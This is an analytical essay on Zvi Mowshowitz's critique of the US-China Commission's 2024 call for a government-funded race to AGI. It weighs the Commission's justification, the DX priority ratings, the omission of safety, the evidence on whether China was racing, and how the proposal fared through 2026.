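# Zvi Mowshowitz on the US-China Commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

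## The Commission's recommendation and the case for it

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the United States Congress, published its annual report. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The original Manhattan Project was the American crash program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Within days Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the recommendation in *AI #91* (2024), under the heading "The Quest for Insane Regulations".

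Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, where he reviews the week's AI news, including model releases, research papers and policy disputes, quoting people at length and responding to them. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, so he was always likely to object to a government document urging a race to build it.

### Who made the recommendation

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. According to the Commission's *About Us* page, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three of its 12 members for renewable two-year terms, so each party fills six seats. The commissioners hold hearings, publish research and help congressional offices with legislation. They cannot make policy, and Congress is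 free to ignore their recommendations. Mowshowitz likewise told his readers not to read too much into the recommendation, because the commissioners were not senior people and their text was not close to actual policy.

All 12 commissioners voted for the *2024 Report to Congress*. According to its opening letter, the Commission held six public hearings and heard from 59 expert witnesses. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The AGI program came first, above a proposal to end the duty-free exemption for imported parcels worth less than $800. Only one hearing was about emerging technologies, while the others covered subjects such as unsafe consumer goods, China's stockpiling and the Middle East. Because the package was so broad, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how strongly any one commissioner felt about AGI.

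### What Congress would have to do

The Commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. The commissioners did not say which standard the program should aim for.

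The Commission asked Congress for two things. The first is broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", along with the money to pay for them, though the Commission named no sum. The second, which has more legal force behind it, is an order to the secretary of defense to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX rating".

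DX is the highest priority rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government have its national defense orders filled ahead of others. Most purchases in the economy are unrated. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.603 Procedures* (2026), an order with the lower rating, DO, takes preference over unrated orders, and a DX order takes preference over both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), part of the Commerce Department, explains what this requires of suppliers.

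In a hypothetical case, a chip maker has agreed to deliver 10,000 AI processors to a commercial cloud company on 1 June under an unrated order. In April, a contractor for the AGI program places a DX-rated order for 10,000 of the same processors, also for 1 June. The chip maker has ten working days to accept or reject the order in writing, and must give reasons if it rejects. If it accepts and can make 20,000 processors by June, both customers get their chips on time. If it can make only 10,000, the program gets all of them and the cloud company waits, even if the cloud company's processors are already finished. The chip maker must also put the DX rating on anything it buys to fill the order, such as memory chips, so its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, have to rearrange their own queues.

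Other military buyers could also lose out. The Bureau's example of a DO order is for a navigation system whose manufacturer needs semiconductors. If those semiconductors ran short, a DX order from the AGI program would take priority.

Mowshowitz relays an argument from Dean Ball, whom Just Security lists as a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Ball argues that the rating would give the government priority access to chips and data center services, and that aggressive use of it could produce a de facto command economy.

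The rating's effect would depend on how much the government bought, since it only helps the government get what it orders. A program that bought a small share of the country's AI chips would inconvenience other buyers, while one that bought most of them would in effect decide which companies could train a large model. The commissioners proposed no limit on how much the program could buy. Their published text also applies the rating to the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include a great deal of ordinary computing. The version Mowshowitz quoted that week was narrower, covering only the "AGI ecosystem". However, factories in Taiwan do most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out, and it's not obvious how much an American priority rating could speed them up.

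Ball's worry looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard recounts how in February 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law that underlies the priority ratings, to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms of service. The threat concerned contract terms rather than priority ratings, and jhallard thinks it is unclear how the law could have applied. But it does show that officials are willing to turn to these powers against an AI developer.

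### Why be first?

The commissioners make their general argument in the third chapter of their report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They argue that some technologies have first-mover advantages, meaning that whoever develops them first gains something latecomers cannot easily take back. They also argue that a country that secures a lead in such technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor and collect the economic benefits for decades.

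The commissioners believed that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that together with like-minded countries it had the edge in advanced chips. But they worried that such leads can disappear. With heavy state support, China had already built a sizable advantage at every stage of the battery supply chain. It had also developed an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national program called Project 596. The commissioners cite a *South China Morning Post* claim that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the targets in "Made in China 2025", its plan for ten high-value industries. They acknowledge that the same system wastes money and has trouble turning patents into breakthroughs. Still, someone who took the battery example seriously could reasonably doubt that an American lead in AI would last without deliberate effort.

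That is an argument for worrying about China and technology in general. For an argument about AGI in particular, we have to look at what individual commissioners said around the time of the report's release. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that throughout history, the countries first to exploit a period of rapid technological change have often been able to shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, 2024). He added that "China is racing towards AGI", a claim that people who follow Chinese AI immediately disputed. His one practical suggestion was to speed up permits for data centers, because energy had become a bottleneck for training large models.

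Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, went further. He said at a hearing on the report that if the Chinese government got to AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. With most technologies, a country that comes second is at a disadvantage only until it catches up. Kuiken claims that with AGI it might never catch up. If that's right, even a modest chance of coming second would justify spending a great deal to avoid it.

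He explained some of his reasoning in a February 2025 interview with Axios, which also revealed that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He had told them to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time with how advanced it was, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His argument is better than Helberg's in one respect, because it holds even if nobody can show that China is racing, though it seems like a dodge to cautious critics.

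Chinese secrecy is a reason to hedge in any important technology, so on its own it isn't enough to determine whether a crash program is the right hedge for AGI.

Kuiken wanted "contract vehicles with AI companies" and left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also relied on contracts with industry. He was describing a government that would buy from AI companies on a large scale and to a deadline, more than one that would run a secret laboratory. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the United States government had it than China's, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which people would have to confront.

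### Aschenbrenner's fuller argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a much more complete case for a government AGI effort in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading, published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him that April, according to an Aalborg University course page. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the Commission's report seemed to reflect the essays' influence.

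Aschenbrenner expects that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will quickly improve itself into superintelligence, and billions of automated scientists will then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a technological gap. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage, perhaps enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. People in the field call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that its holder could prevail over all rivals.

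The case depends almost entirely on that speed. If progress after AGI were slow, or if factories and field tests delayed new weapons, a one-year lead would matter about as much as it usually does. Aschenbrenner grants that frictions may exist, but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would make enough progress anyway.

He also argues that China could compete. It could already make good enough chips, though less efficiently, and in the past decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He adds that it could steal the algorithms it lacked. But he expects this only "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, which is a weaker claim than Helberg's.

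In *The Project*, named after his term for a government-run AGI effort, Aschenbrenner argues for government control mainly on security grounds. A private company probably cannot stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, and stealing them would give that state the AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lends him some support, citing a report by the research organization RAND which found that preventing such theft may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should personally command what amounts to the most powerful weapon in the world, and that companies in commercial competition will be tempted to skimp on safety.

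None of this requires literal nationalization. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, with Congress involved and perhaps Senate confirmation for key officials. He wants to include allied democracies in the project and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that some such project will happen, probably by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. He says he is unsure the government would be competent to run it, but he also calls it the only sane option, so the essay is not purely descriptive.

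He wants the United States to win partly for the sake of safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let it pause for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period to check that its systems were under control, whereas with a two-month lead it would not risk stopping.

The Commission's recommendation keeps the race and the contracts but leaves out most of the rest. Security is the oddest omission if Hammond is right that the argument came from Aschenbrenner, who thinks that without far better protection American labs might as well be handing superintelligence to Beijing. The two actions the Commission specified would give those labs more money and chips, but neither would make their work harder to steal.

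## What Mowshowitz found missing: justification and safety

Mowshowitz complained at the top of that week's newsletter that the commissioners wanted a race to AGI "without actually understanding what that would mean" and without justifying it anywhere in a huge report. His section on the proposal is short and takes most of its evidence from other people. He holds some of the claims more strongly than the people he quotes, so it helps to separate his views from theirs.

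### What he claims himself

Mowshowitz says the recommendation isn't a serious proposal for a Manhattan Project, joking that a key part of any such project is not telling people about it. He calls it "a clear attempt to shift the overton window", meaning the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. A proposal can do this without being adopted, by making milder ones sound reasonable later. He adds that the recommendation comes "with zero mention of any downside risks".

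He then mostly quotes others: the journalist Garrison Lovely and the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the evidence about China, Ball on the missing justification, and Hammond on how unprepared institutions are for real AGI. Mowshowitz himself says he strongly believes that nobody has made a convincing case for The Project, in the Commission's report or anywhere else, and that any such action would be premature.

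That goes well beyond Ball, who described his own opposition as "lightly, rather than strongly, held". It is also the least supported claim in the passage. "Anywhere else" has to include Aschenbrenner's essays, but Mowshowitz doesn't argue against them here, so readers who found them convincing have little reason to change their minds. His claim that the Commission failed to make the case is much easier to check.

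### Ball's three zeros

Ball reported that in nearly 800 pages he found no weighing of tradeoffs, no attempt to persuade, and no details beyond the text of the recommendation. The idea bothered him less than the lack of any effort to justify "such a radical step".

He is right about the details. The commissioners named no budget, deadline or agency to run the program, and Martina and Tong noted on the day of release that the commission had given no specific investment strategies. A staffer drafting a bill from the AGI recommendation would have to invent most of it. The commission's fourth recommendation, on export controls, is specific enough to start drafting from. It would have the Commerce Department send Congress information about certain licenses within 30 days, and would set up a task force with members from five named departments, reporting to the national security advisor.

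The missing agency matters because the commissioners proposed contracts without saying who would plan the work. Kuiken's precedents, the Manhattan and Apollo projects, also relied on contracts, but *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, points out that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both projects and seldom bought components off the shelf.

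Ball is slightly unfair on persuasion. The commissioners did make a general argument about first movers and the balance of power that could be extended to AGI, but they didn't extend it themselves. Their two-page introduction to the whole report gives little hint of the top recommendation. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of industries that also includes aviation and batteries, and closes by calling for closer coordination with allies on trade and investment.

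The missing tradeoffs are the oddest part, because the technology chapter has plenty of material for weighing them. The Commission's staff describe how China steers money into favored industries through "guidance funds", which mix state and private capital. They quote researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who found that "most guidance funds fail to live up to their ambitions" and blamed unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, incompetent management and a lack of market discipline. The staff also report a complaint from the head of Baidu, the Chinese search company, that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Most experts thought that the United States, where private companies made these decisions, was ahead.

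Someone could still want an American crash program after reading all that, but they would have to argue for it, and the commissioners didn't. One possible argument is that a single program with one goal might avoid the waste that comes from spreading money across hundreds of local funds.

### Was it a trial balloon?

Ball thought the recommendation read like an insertion, and tentatively concluded that some of the report's authors had added it as a trial balloon, an idea floated in public to see how people react. As far as he could tell, "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report. The recommendation's prose also seemed unlike the rest, especially the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

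The first part holds up well. The chapter's account of chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses contains neither term outside the recommendation printed at the front. The staff even discuss China's atomic bomb program without mentioning the American one. Lovely found a handful of references to AGI in the full report, all in the sections making the recommendation. We would expect several such references even if Ball is right, because the Commission prints its recommendations more than once.

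"Usurp" is much weaker evidence. Mowshowitz quoted the word, as did MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, in its report on the release, and The Washington Times was still quoting it a week later. However, the Commission's published summary and chapter both now have "surpass". It makes little sense to usurp a mind, so someone probably typed the wrong word and someone else fixed it. Such a slip is very little evidence of who wrote the passage, but it does suggest that nobody read the Commission's most important paragraph very carefully before it went out.

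Kuiken told Axios that he had pitched the idea himself, so it seems to have come from a commissioner rather than from the staff's research, much as Ball suspected. The other commissioners heard his pitch and let the proposal go first on the list, though their unanimous vote shows little about their enthusiasm for AGI.

It doesn't look like a trial balloon either, at least not for Kuiken. He talked about acting decisively to get a "strategic North Star project off the ground", and Axios reported that commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. People who are only testing the public's reaction don't usually keep lobbying after it is bad.

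Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, took Ball's analysis to mean that the idea was a throwaway line designed to grab attention. It also raised Helberg's possible motives, noting that he was a close friend of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and wanted influence in Trump's circle. Helberg was clearly interested in the subject. He gave an opening statement at the February 2024 hearing that the chapter draws on, according to the Commission's transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). But if the idea was Kuiken's, Helberg's friendships don't explain much about where it came from, and they have no bearing on whether it was a good idea.

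### Do the errors matter?

Lovely also listed technical mistakes in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published on his site Obsolete. The staff refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT launched on a model called GPT-3.5, and Lovely complains that they confuse the chatbot with its underlying models when comparing American and Chinese systems. They call OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Their statement that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code" is meaningless.

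Mowshowitz could have added other errors. The staff credit Huawei with 33 clusters of data centers outside China, Alibaba with 28 and Tencent with 22, but give the total as 81 instead of 83. They also write that a floating point operation, the basic unit for counting computation, "enables the representation of extremely large numbers with greater precision". It is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

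Mowshowitz thought such mistakes "don't inherently matter", though someone who knew the field shouldn't make them. Readers of Lovely's post argued more strongly against Lovely, saying that you can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would be an enormous deal, and that picking at errors turns a badly needed discussion into a fight. Lovely answered that it isn't too much to ask a commission recommending an AI arms race to have its draft read by one person who knows there is no ChatGPT-3.

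Both sides have a point, but the errors are concentrated in certain places. The staff are pretty careful about chips. They report Huawei's claim that one of its AI chips reaches up to 80 percent of the performance of a leading Nvidia chip in training large models, then cite an outside analysis finding that the improvement was smaller than advertised. When they use figures on Chinese military contracts, they warn that the data cover only part of 2020. Most of the glaring errors come where they explain what AI models are. The mistakes are therefore a reason to doubt that anyone involved had thought hard about AGI, the subject of the top recommendation, but not a reason to distrust the chapter on Chinese industrial policy.

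Lovely's most serious complaint is that, as written, it isn't clear what achieving AGI would mean. The commissioners give two conflicting standards for it, yet it is supposed to be the goal of a wartime effort. The conflict would affect every contract. A company could say it had finished the job by the first standard, and the government could reply that it had barely started by the second.

### What about safety?

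Mowshowitz is right that the recommendation makes "zero mention of any downside risks". The only standard the commissioners set for the contracts is "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They don't ask for testing, outside evaluation, or research on keeping AGI under control.

It would be false as a description of the whole report. The technology chapter has a box on AI safety diplomacy, which covers China's attendance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Biden and Xi's agreement that November to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and the closed-door meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. Elsewhere, the staff write that experts in both countries worry that AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions, and that an enemy could poison the data military systems rely on.

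But the staff discuss safety talks mainly as a test of China's sincerity, and conclude that Beijing will talk about safety while avoiding firm commitments on military AI. They discuss hasty decisions as a reason Chinese leaders might hesitate to trust AI in war. They don't consider the risk Mowshowitz cares about most, that an American AGI might do things its builders never intended.

The commissioners supported safety checks and oversight for risks from China. They wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate whether safety testing certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices could be trusted. They wanted the health department to approve and then monitor Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. They also suggested restricting or banning imports of Chinese humanoid robots with advanced dexterity,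 movement and intelligence. But they proposed no safeguards for an American-built machine smarter than any human.

In the commissioners' defense, their mandate was to study how ties with China affect national security, and a short recommendation can't cover every design detail. Congress could add safety rules when it wrote the law, or the executive branch could put them in the contracts. The paper *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes a government-run project as its scenario and deals with safeguards for it, so proposing such a project is compatible with working on its safety. Still, the commissioners made 32 recommendations and could easily have included a sentence asking for safeguards.

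An Axios reporter gave the commission a chance to address the omission by asking how it had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI, and whether it thought the concern was real.

Kuiken's reply more or less answers the second half of the question, since he accepts that there are risks, but it doesn't answer the first half. Preferring American democracy to the Chinese government is a view about who should control AGI. The reporter was asking what happens if nobody controls it, in which case it would be no safer if Americans had built it. Kuiken also spoke of the conversation about risk as still to come, which makes it sound as if the commissioners had not considered risk when they voted.

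Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, answered the question about regulation. He didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic to regulations in a field like this as things unfold", and said the lack of them didn't concern him yet. He would worry more if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". That answer takes a position, ranking the risk of falling behind China above the risk of regulating too slowly. But he doesn't say what would have to happen before he wanted regulation, or how anyone would notice in time if the program were moving as fast as the commissioners hoped. Axios condensed the interview, so he and Kuiken may have said more than it printed.

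### What came of it

Mowshowitz's assessment that the program was "not that close to actual policy" has held up so far. Congress has not created such a program, and the Pentagon does not appear to have given AI chips or data centers a DX rating.

The closest thing to the proposed AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and puts the Department of Energy in charge of planning and running it. However, its purpose is to speed up science. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with large federal scientific datasets, train AI models on them, and use those models to test hypotheses and automate research in fields like fusion and biotechnology. The platform could also help people trying to build AGI, but that isn't its stated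 goal.

The comparison lends some support to Mowshowitz's point about the Overton window. By late 2025 a president could describe a federal AI program as a new Manhattan Project without sounding eccentric. It's hard to say how much the Commission contributed to this, because Aschenbrenner had been making the analogy for longer and many others had picked it up. Mowshowitz had only thin evidence at the time, a single news story about Trump and the AI race with China that cited the report, though by his own account not as its most prominent source.

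He did worse on the Commission's second recommendation, ending the duty-free exemption for cheap parcels. He thought this might be "even crazier" than the AGI program, and gave no argument beyond "These people just… say things." Trump ended the exemption for parcels from China and Hong Kong in May 2025, Congress passed a law in July to repeal it from 2027, and Trump ended it for the rest of the world in August. The commissioners had asked to end it only for goods sold through online marketplaces. They can't take much credit, because the Biden administration had moved to narrow the exemption before their report came out. But the change shows that an idea on their list could be much closer to policy than it looked to an AI writer.

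The claim that "the commission are not senior people" hasn't aged well either. Helberg became under secretary of state for economic affairs in October 2025. Schriver is now the Commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, according to its page for the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). But Ball, one of the recommendation's best-known critics, got closer to AI policy than its author did, joining the White House in 2025 and helping draft the administration's AI Action Plan.

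The Commission seems to have moved on to other worries. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its AI proposals that year focused on robots. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists proposals to investigate Chinese robot makers for dumping and to widen export controls on autonomous systems. The 2026 report, published on 18 November, has 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as its main themes. The report's two technology chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from chips to models.

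*Two Loops* (2026), a Commission staff paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a guide to key AI concepts. But it warns that China can build an advantage without the best chips by spreading free, open models through its factories and collecting data from their use. If that is the danger, getting to AGI first might not be enough to deal with it, and the case for ranking a crash program first looks weaker than it did to the commissioners in 2024.

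## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Helberg told Martina and Tong that "China is racing towards AGI". Most readers would have taken him to mean that the Chinese state was running a program to build AGI, since he and his colleagues had just recommended an American one. He could also have meant that the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, which nobody disputes, or that Chinese companies were copying the best American models as fast as they could.

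Showing that China was racing to build AGI takes different evidence from showing that it wanted to lead in AI. A government can want to lead in AI for the same reasons it wants to lead in electric cars, and a company can copy a rival's chatbot just to sell one. Neither has to care whether a machine ever matches people at everything. A state AGI program would leave other traces, such as a budget, an agency in charge, and scarce chips going to a few chosen labs.

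Private Chinese efforts still matter to the Commission's argument. Kuiken feared that the Chinese government would get AGI first, which it could do by taking over a company's system. The Commission's staff hinted at this when they called some Chinese AI efforts "ostensibly private". But a company short of chips and money can't mobilize a country's resources, so a commercial race in China is a weaker reason for an American crash program than a Chinese crash program would be.

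### The evidence in November 2024

Mowshowitz wrote that the commissioners "claim China is doing the same" without substantive evidence. This is a little unfair to most of them, because Helberg made that claim and the recommendation contains no claim about what China is doing.

Mowshowitz relied on Lovely, who had searched the 793-page report for the best evidence for Helberg's claim that China was racing to build AGI and found none. Lovely asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. Lovely added that he wasn't claiming China was definitely not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who often talks to Chinese AI experts, didn't know of any evidence for Helberg's claim either.

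Lovely later told a reader that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI was itself pretty convincing evidence against one. That depends on how hard the staff looked, and they were comparing two countries' industries rather than searching specifically for an AGI program. But they covered Chinese AI in enough detail to describe a chatbot built on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, so they would probably have mentioned a national AGI program if their witnesses had told them about one.

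Helberg might also have known something he couldn't publish. According to the Commission's opening letter, the commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. The letter's examples of the topics include Hong Kong's security law and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies would also be odd if they had already told the commissioners about a Chinese AGI program.

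The staff's findings suggest that China was a strong competitor but was behind. They judged that the United States led in AI models and that China was having "mixed success" across the main parts of the competition. Much of the state money they describe went into chips. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 exceeded $150 billion. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, which looks more like a crowded market than a Manhattan Project.

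Beijing was also slowing those companies down. Before releasing a model, a company had to pass a government security review and prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether the model gave "safe" answers. It also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government could impose all this and still want AGI, but these rules make it less likely that China was racing to build it.

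Lovely also revisits the often-quoted plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go. The council wanted China to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion in today's money. He compares this with market forecasts for 2030. The target is only a bit higher than the $155 billion forecast for China and lower than the $224 billion forecast for the United States, out of $827 billion worldwide. Lovely sees this as a normal industrial ambition. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person every year, and nobody expecting that would set such a modest target.

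Lovely reads the 2017 plan well, but it's a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. As one reader objected, almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since 2017, and if Beijing had adopted a secret AGI policy, it would probably have done so recently. Lovely agreed that the plan wasn't the best guide to China's intentions. He had also cited newer material, including a Communist Party document from July 2024 that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI, called the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. But Lovely acknowledged that governments have reasons to exaggerate how cooperative they are. The 2017 plan is enough to answer people who cite it as proof of an AGI race, but it can't rule one out.

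### Another missile gap?

Mowshowitz called the recommendation "the 'missile gap' once more", a comparison Lovely had also made. In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a huge military buildup. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

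The episode shows that the US government can be confidently wrong about a rival and spend a great deal of money before finding out, but it doesn't show that Helberg was wrong. A hawk could just as easily cite the opposite mistake, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence thought it likely.

The comparison is also loose in two ways. Believers in the missile gap thought the United States had fallen behind, whereas the Commission thought it was ahead and might lose its lead. The Soviets were also known to be building missiles, so the dispute was over how many, which analysts could settle by counting launch sites in satellite photographs. Helberg's claim was about China's goal, which photographs can't show directly, although an AGI program of any size would need data centers and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely.

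### How closely Chinese labs follow

The best evidence for worrying about China that week appeared elsewhere in Mowshowitz's newsletter. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a preview of R1, which, like OpenAI's o1, reasons through a problem at length before answering. Ball called it the first credible Chinese replication of o1's approach, about nine weeks after o1 came out. Mowshowitz thought the benchmarks largely supported this, though too few people had used the model to be sure. He added that if DeepSeek had needed to wait for regulators, it had copied o1 even faster than it seemed.

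Mowshowitz didn't connect this to the Commission's proposal, and he probably should have. The Commission's staff finished their research on 11 October, before the preview came out, and their sources thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Alibaba's chairman had said at least two years. A copy made in nine weeks makes those estimates look out of date, at least for this kind of model, and makes an American lead look fragile. But we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the Chinese state had an AGI program.

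Later estimates also put the gap well below a year or two. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China center, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed America's by "several months or more". *Two Loops*, the Commission staff paper from March, describes a gap that narrowed dramatically in 2025, even though American labs had far more computing power. By the paper's estimates, the largest American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

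Chinese labs progressed partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds in a joint November report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Chan agrees that Chinese labs have done this on a large scale and that someone should stop them, but he thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model. He points to published Chinese research that American researchers recognize as original.

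This disagreement matters for predicting who gets to AGI first. If the committee is right, Chinese labs depend on having somebody ahead of them to copy and would struggle to take the lead, whereas Chan's view implies they could keep advancing on their own. His view seems more plausible to me as an account of the whole record, since copying outputs doesn't explain new designs that make models cheaper to run.

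### Can Kuiken's argument lose?

DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025, and it startled Washington. Kuiken could fairly say he had seen something like it coming, because he had told his fellow commissioners to expect surprises from China. But detecting this one didn't require spying, since the preview had been on a public website since November, with 50 free messages a day.

By May he had gone further, saying at a think tank event, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that Americans should assume this "at all times" and that an AI arms race was basically already under way.

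It's hard to see what could prove him wrong. If Chinese models look weak, he can say the good ones are hidden, and if they look strong, he can say he warned us. His claim about China is useless because he would make it whatever China was doing.

Kuiken's rule makes more sense as a rule for planning. People lock their doors without evidence that a burglar is coming, but a lock costs far less than the American AGI program, which Kuiken put at $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years. His rule would also support a crash program in quantum communications, where the Commission's staff thought China was already an early leader.

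A weaker version of his argument would be testable. If China were hiding a much better model, training it might have left signs, such as leading researchers who stopped publishing or big data centers that no company seemed to use. In its tenth recommendation, the commission wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess within 180 days how well American agencies could spot signs that China was preparing for war, such as growing stockpiles of oil and coal. It could have asked for a similar assessment of chips and data centers, which would have cost very little compared with a Manhattan Project.

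Kuiken has since tried to see for himself, leading a delegation to China in July 2026 on the Commission's first visit in seven years. He complained that the delegation couldn't get many of the meetings it wanted, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Secrecy is one possible explanation. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, offered another. He said Beijing sees the Commission as a player in American policy, and that letting technology executives speak frankly to it carries risks for little benefit.

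### What Beijing seems to want

Chan disputed Helberg's claim, testifying that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" and that they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He cited the 2017 plan and the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025 with targets for adopting AI in industry and public services. He also said the latest Five-Year Plan puts major emphasis on robots and other AI that acts in the physical world.

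He does think China has a "Manhattan Project-like program", but for semiconductors. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls, with a particular focus on chips. By 2024 the state had already steered $150 billion into the industry, at least five times what Kuiken wanted for AGI. But the chip program doesn't show whether the government secretly wanted AGI. A government that did would start with chips, because they are what Chinese labs lack most, but so would one that wanted phones, cars and weapons that Washington couldn't cut off.

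The Commission's own researchers have moved closer to Chan's view. *Two Loops* separates AGI from "general AI", the Chinese policy term for broadly capable systems that firms can adapt to particular industries. Translators often render the term as "artificial general intelligence", though Chinese documents don't use it to mean a machine as intelligent as a person. This can mislead anyone collecting evidence, because an official Chinese text that mentions "AGI" in English translation may refer only to a more versatile factory model.

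*Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown's research center CSET, describes "AGI initiatives" in the city of Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems, and treats them as part of China's pursuit of general AI. This suggests that some people with official backing do care about general intelligence. But Wuhan is one city, and its computing centers were due to reach about 30 exaflops in 2025, a tenth of the national target for that year, so its initiatives don't show that China had a national crash program.

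*An anon asks the question*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI, and gives the Skeptic the stronger case, especially on government policy. It finds no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon, and no effort to pool the country's resources to build it. The Believer's best point is that DeepSeek's success led to high-level meetings and new investment, but much of the excitement went into products, including air conditioners with DeepSeek built in.

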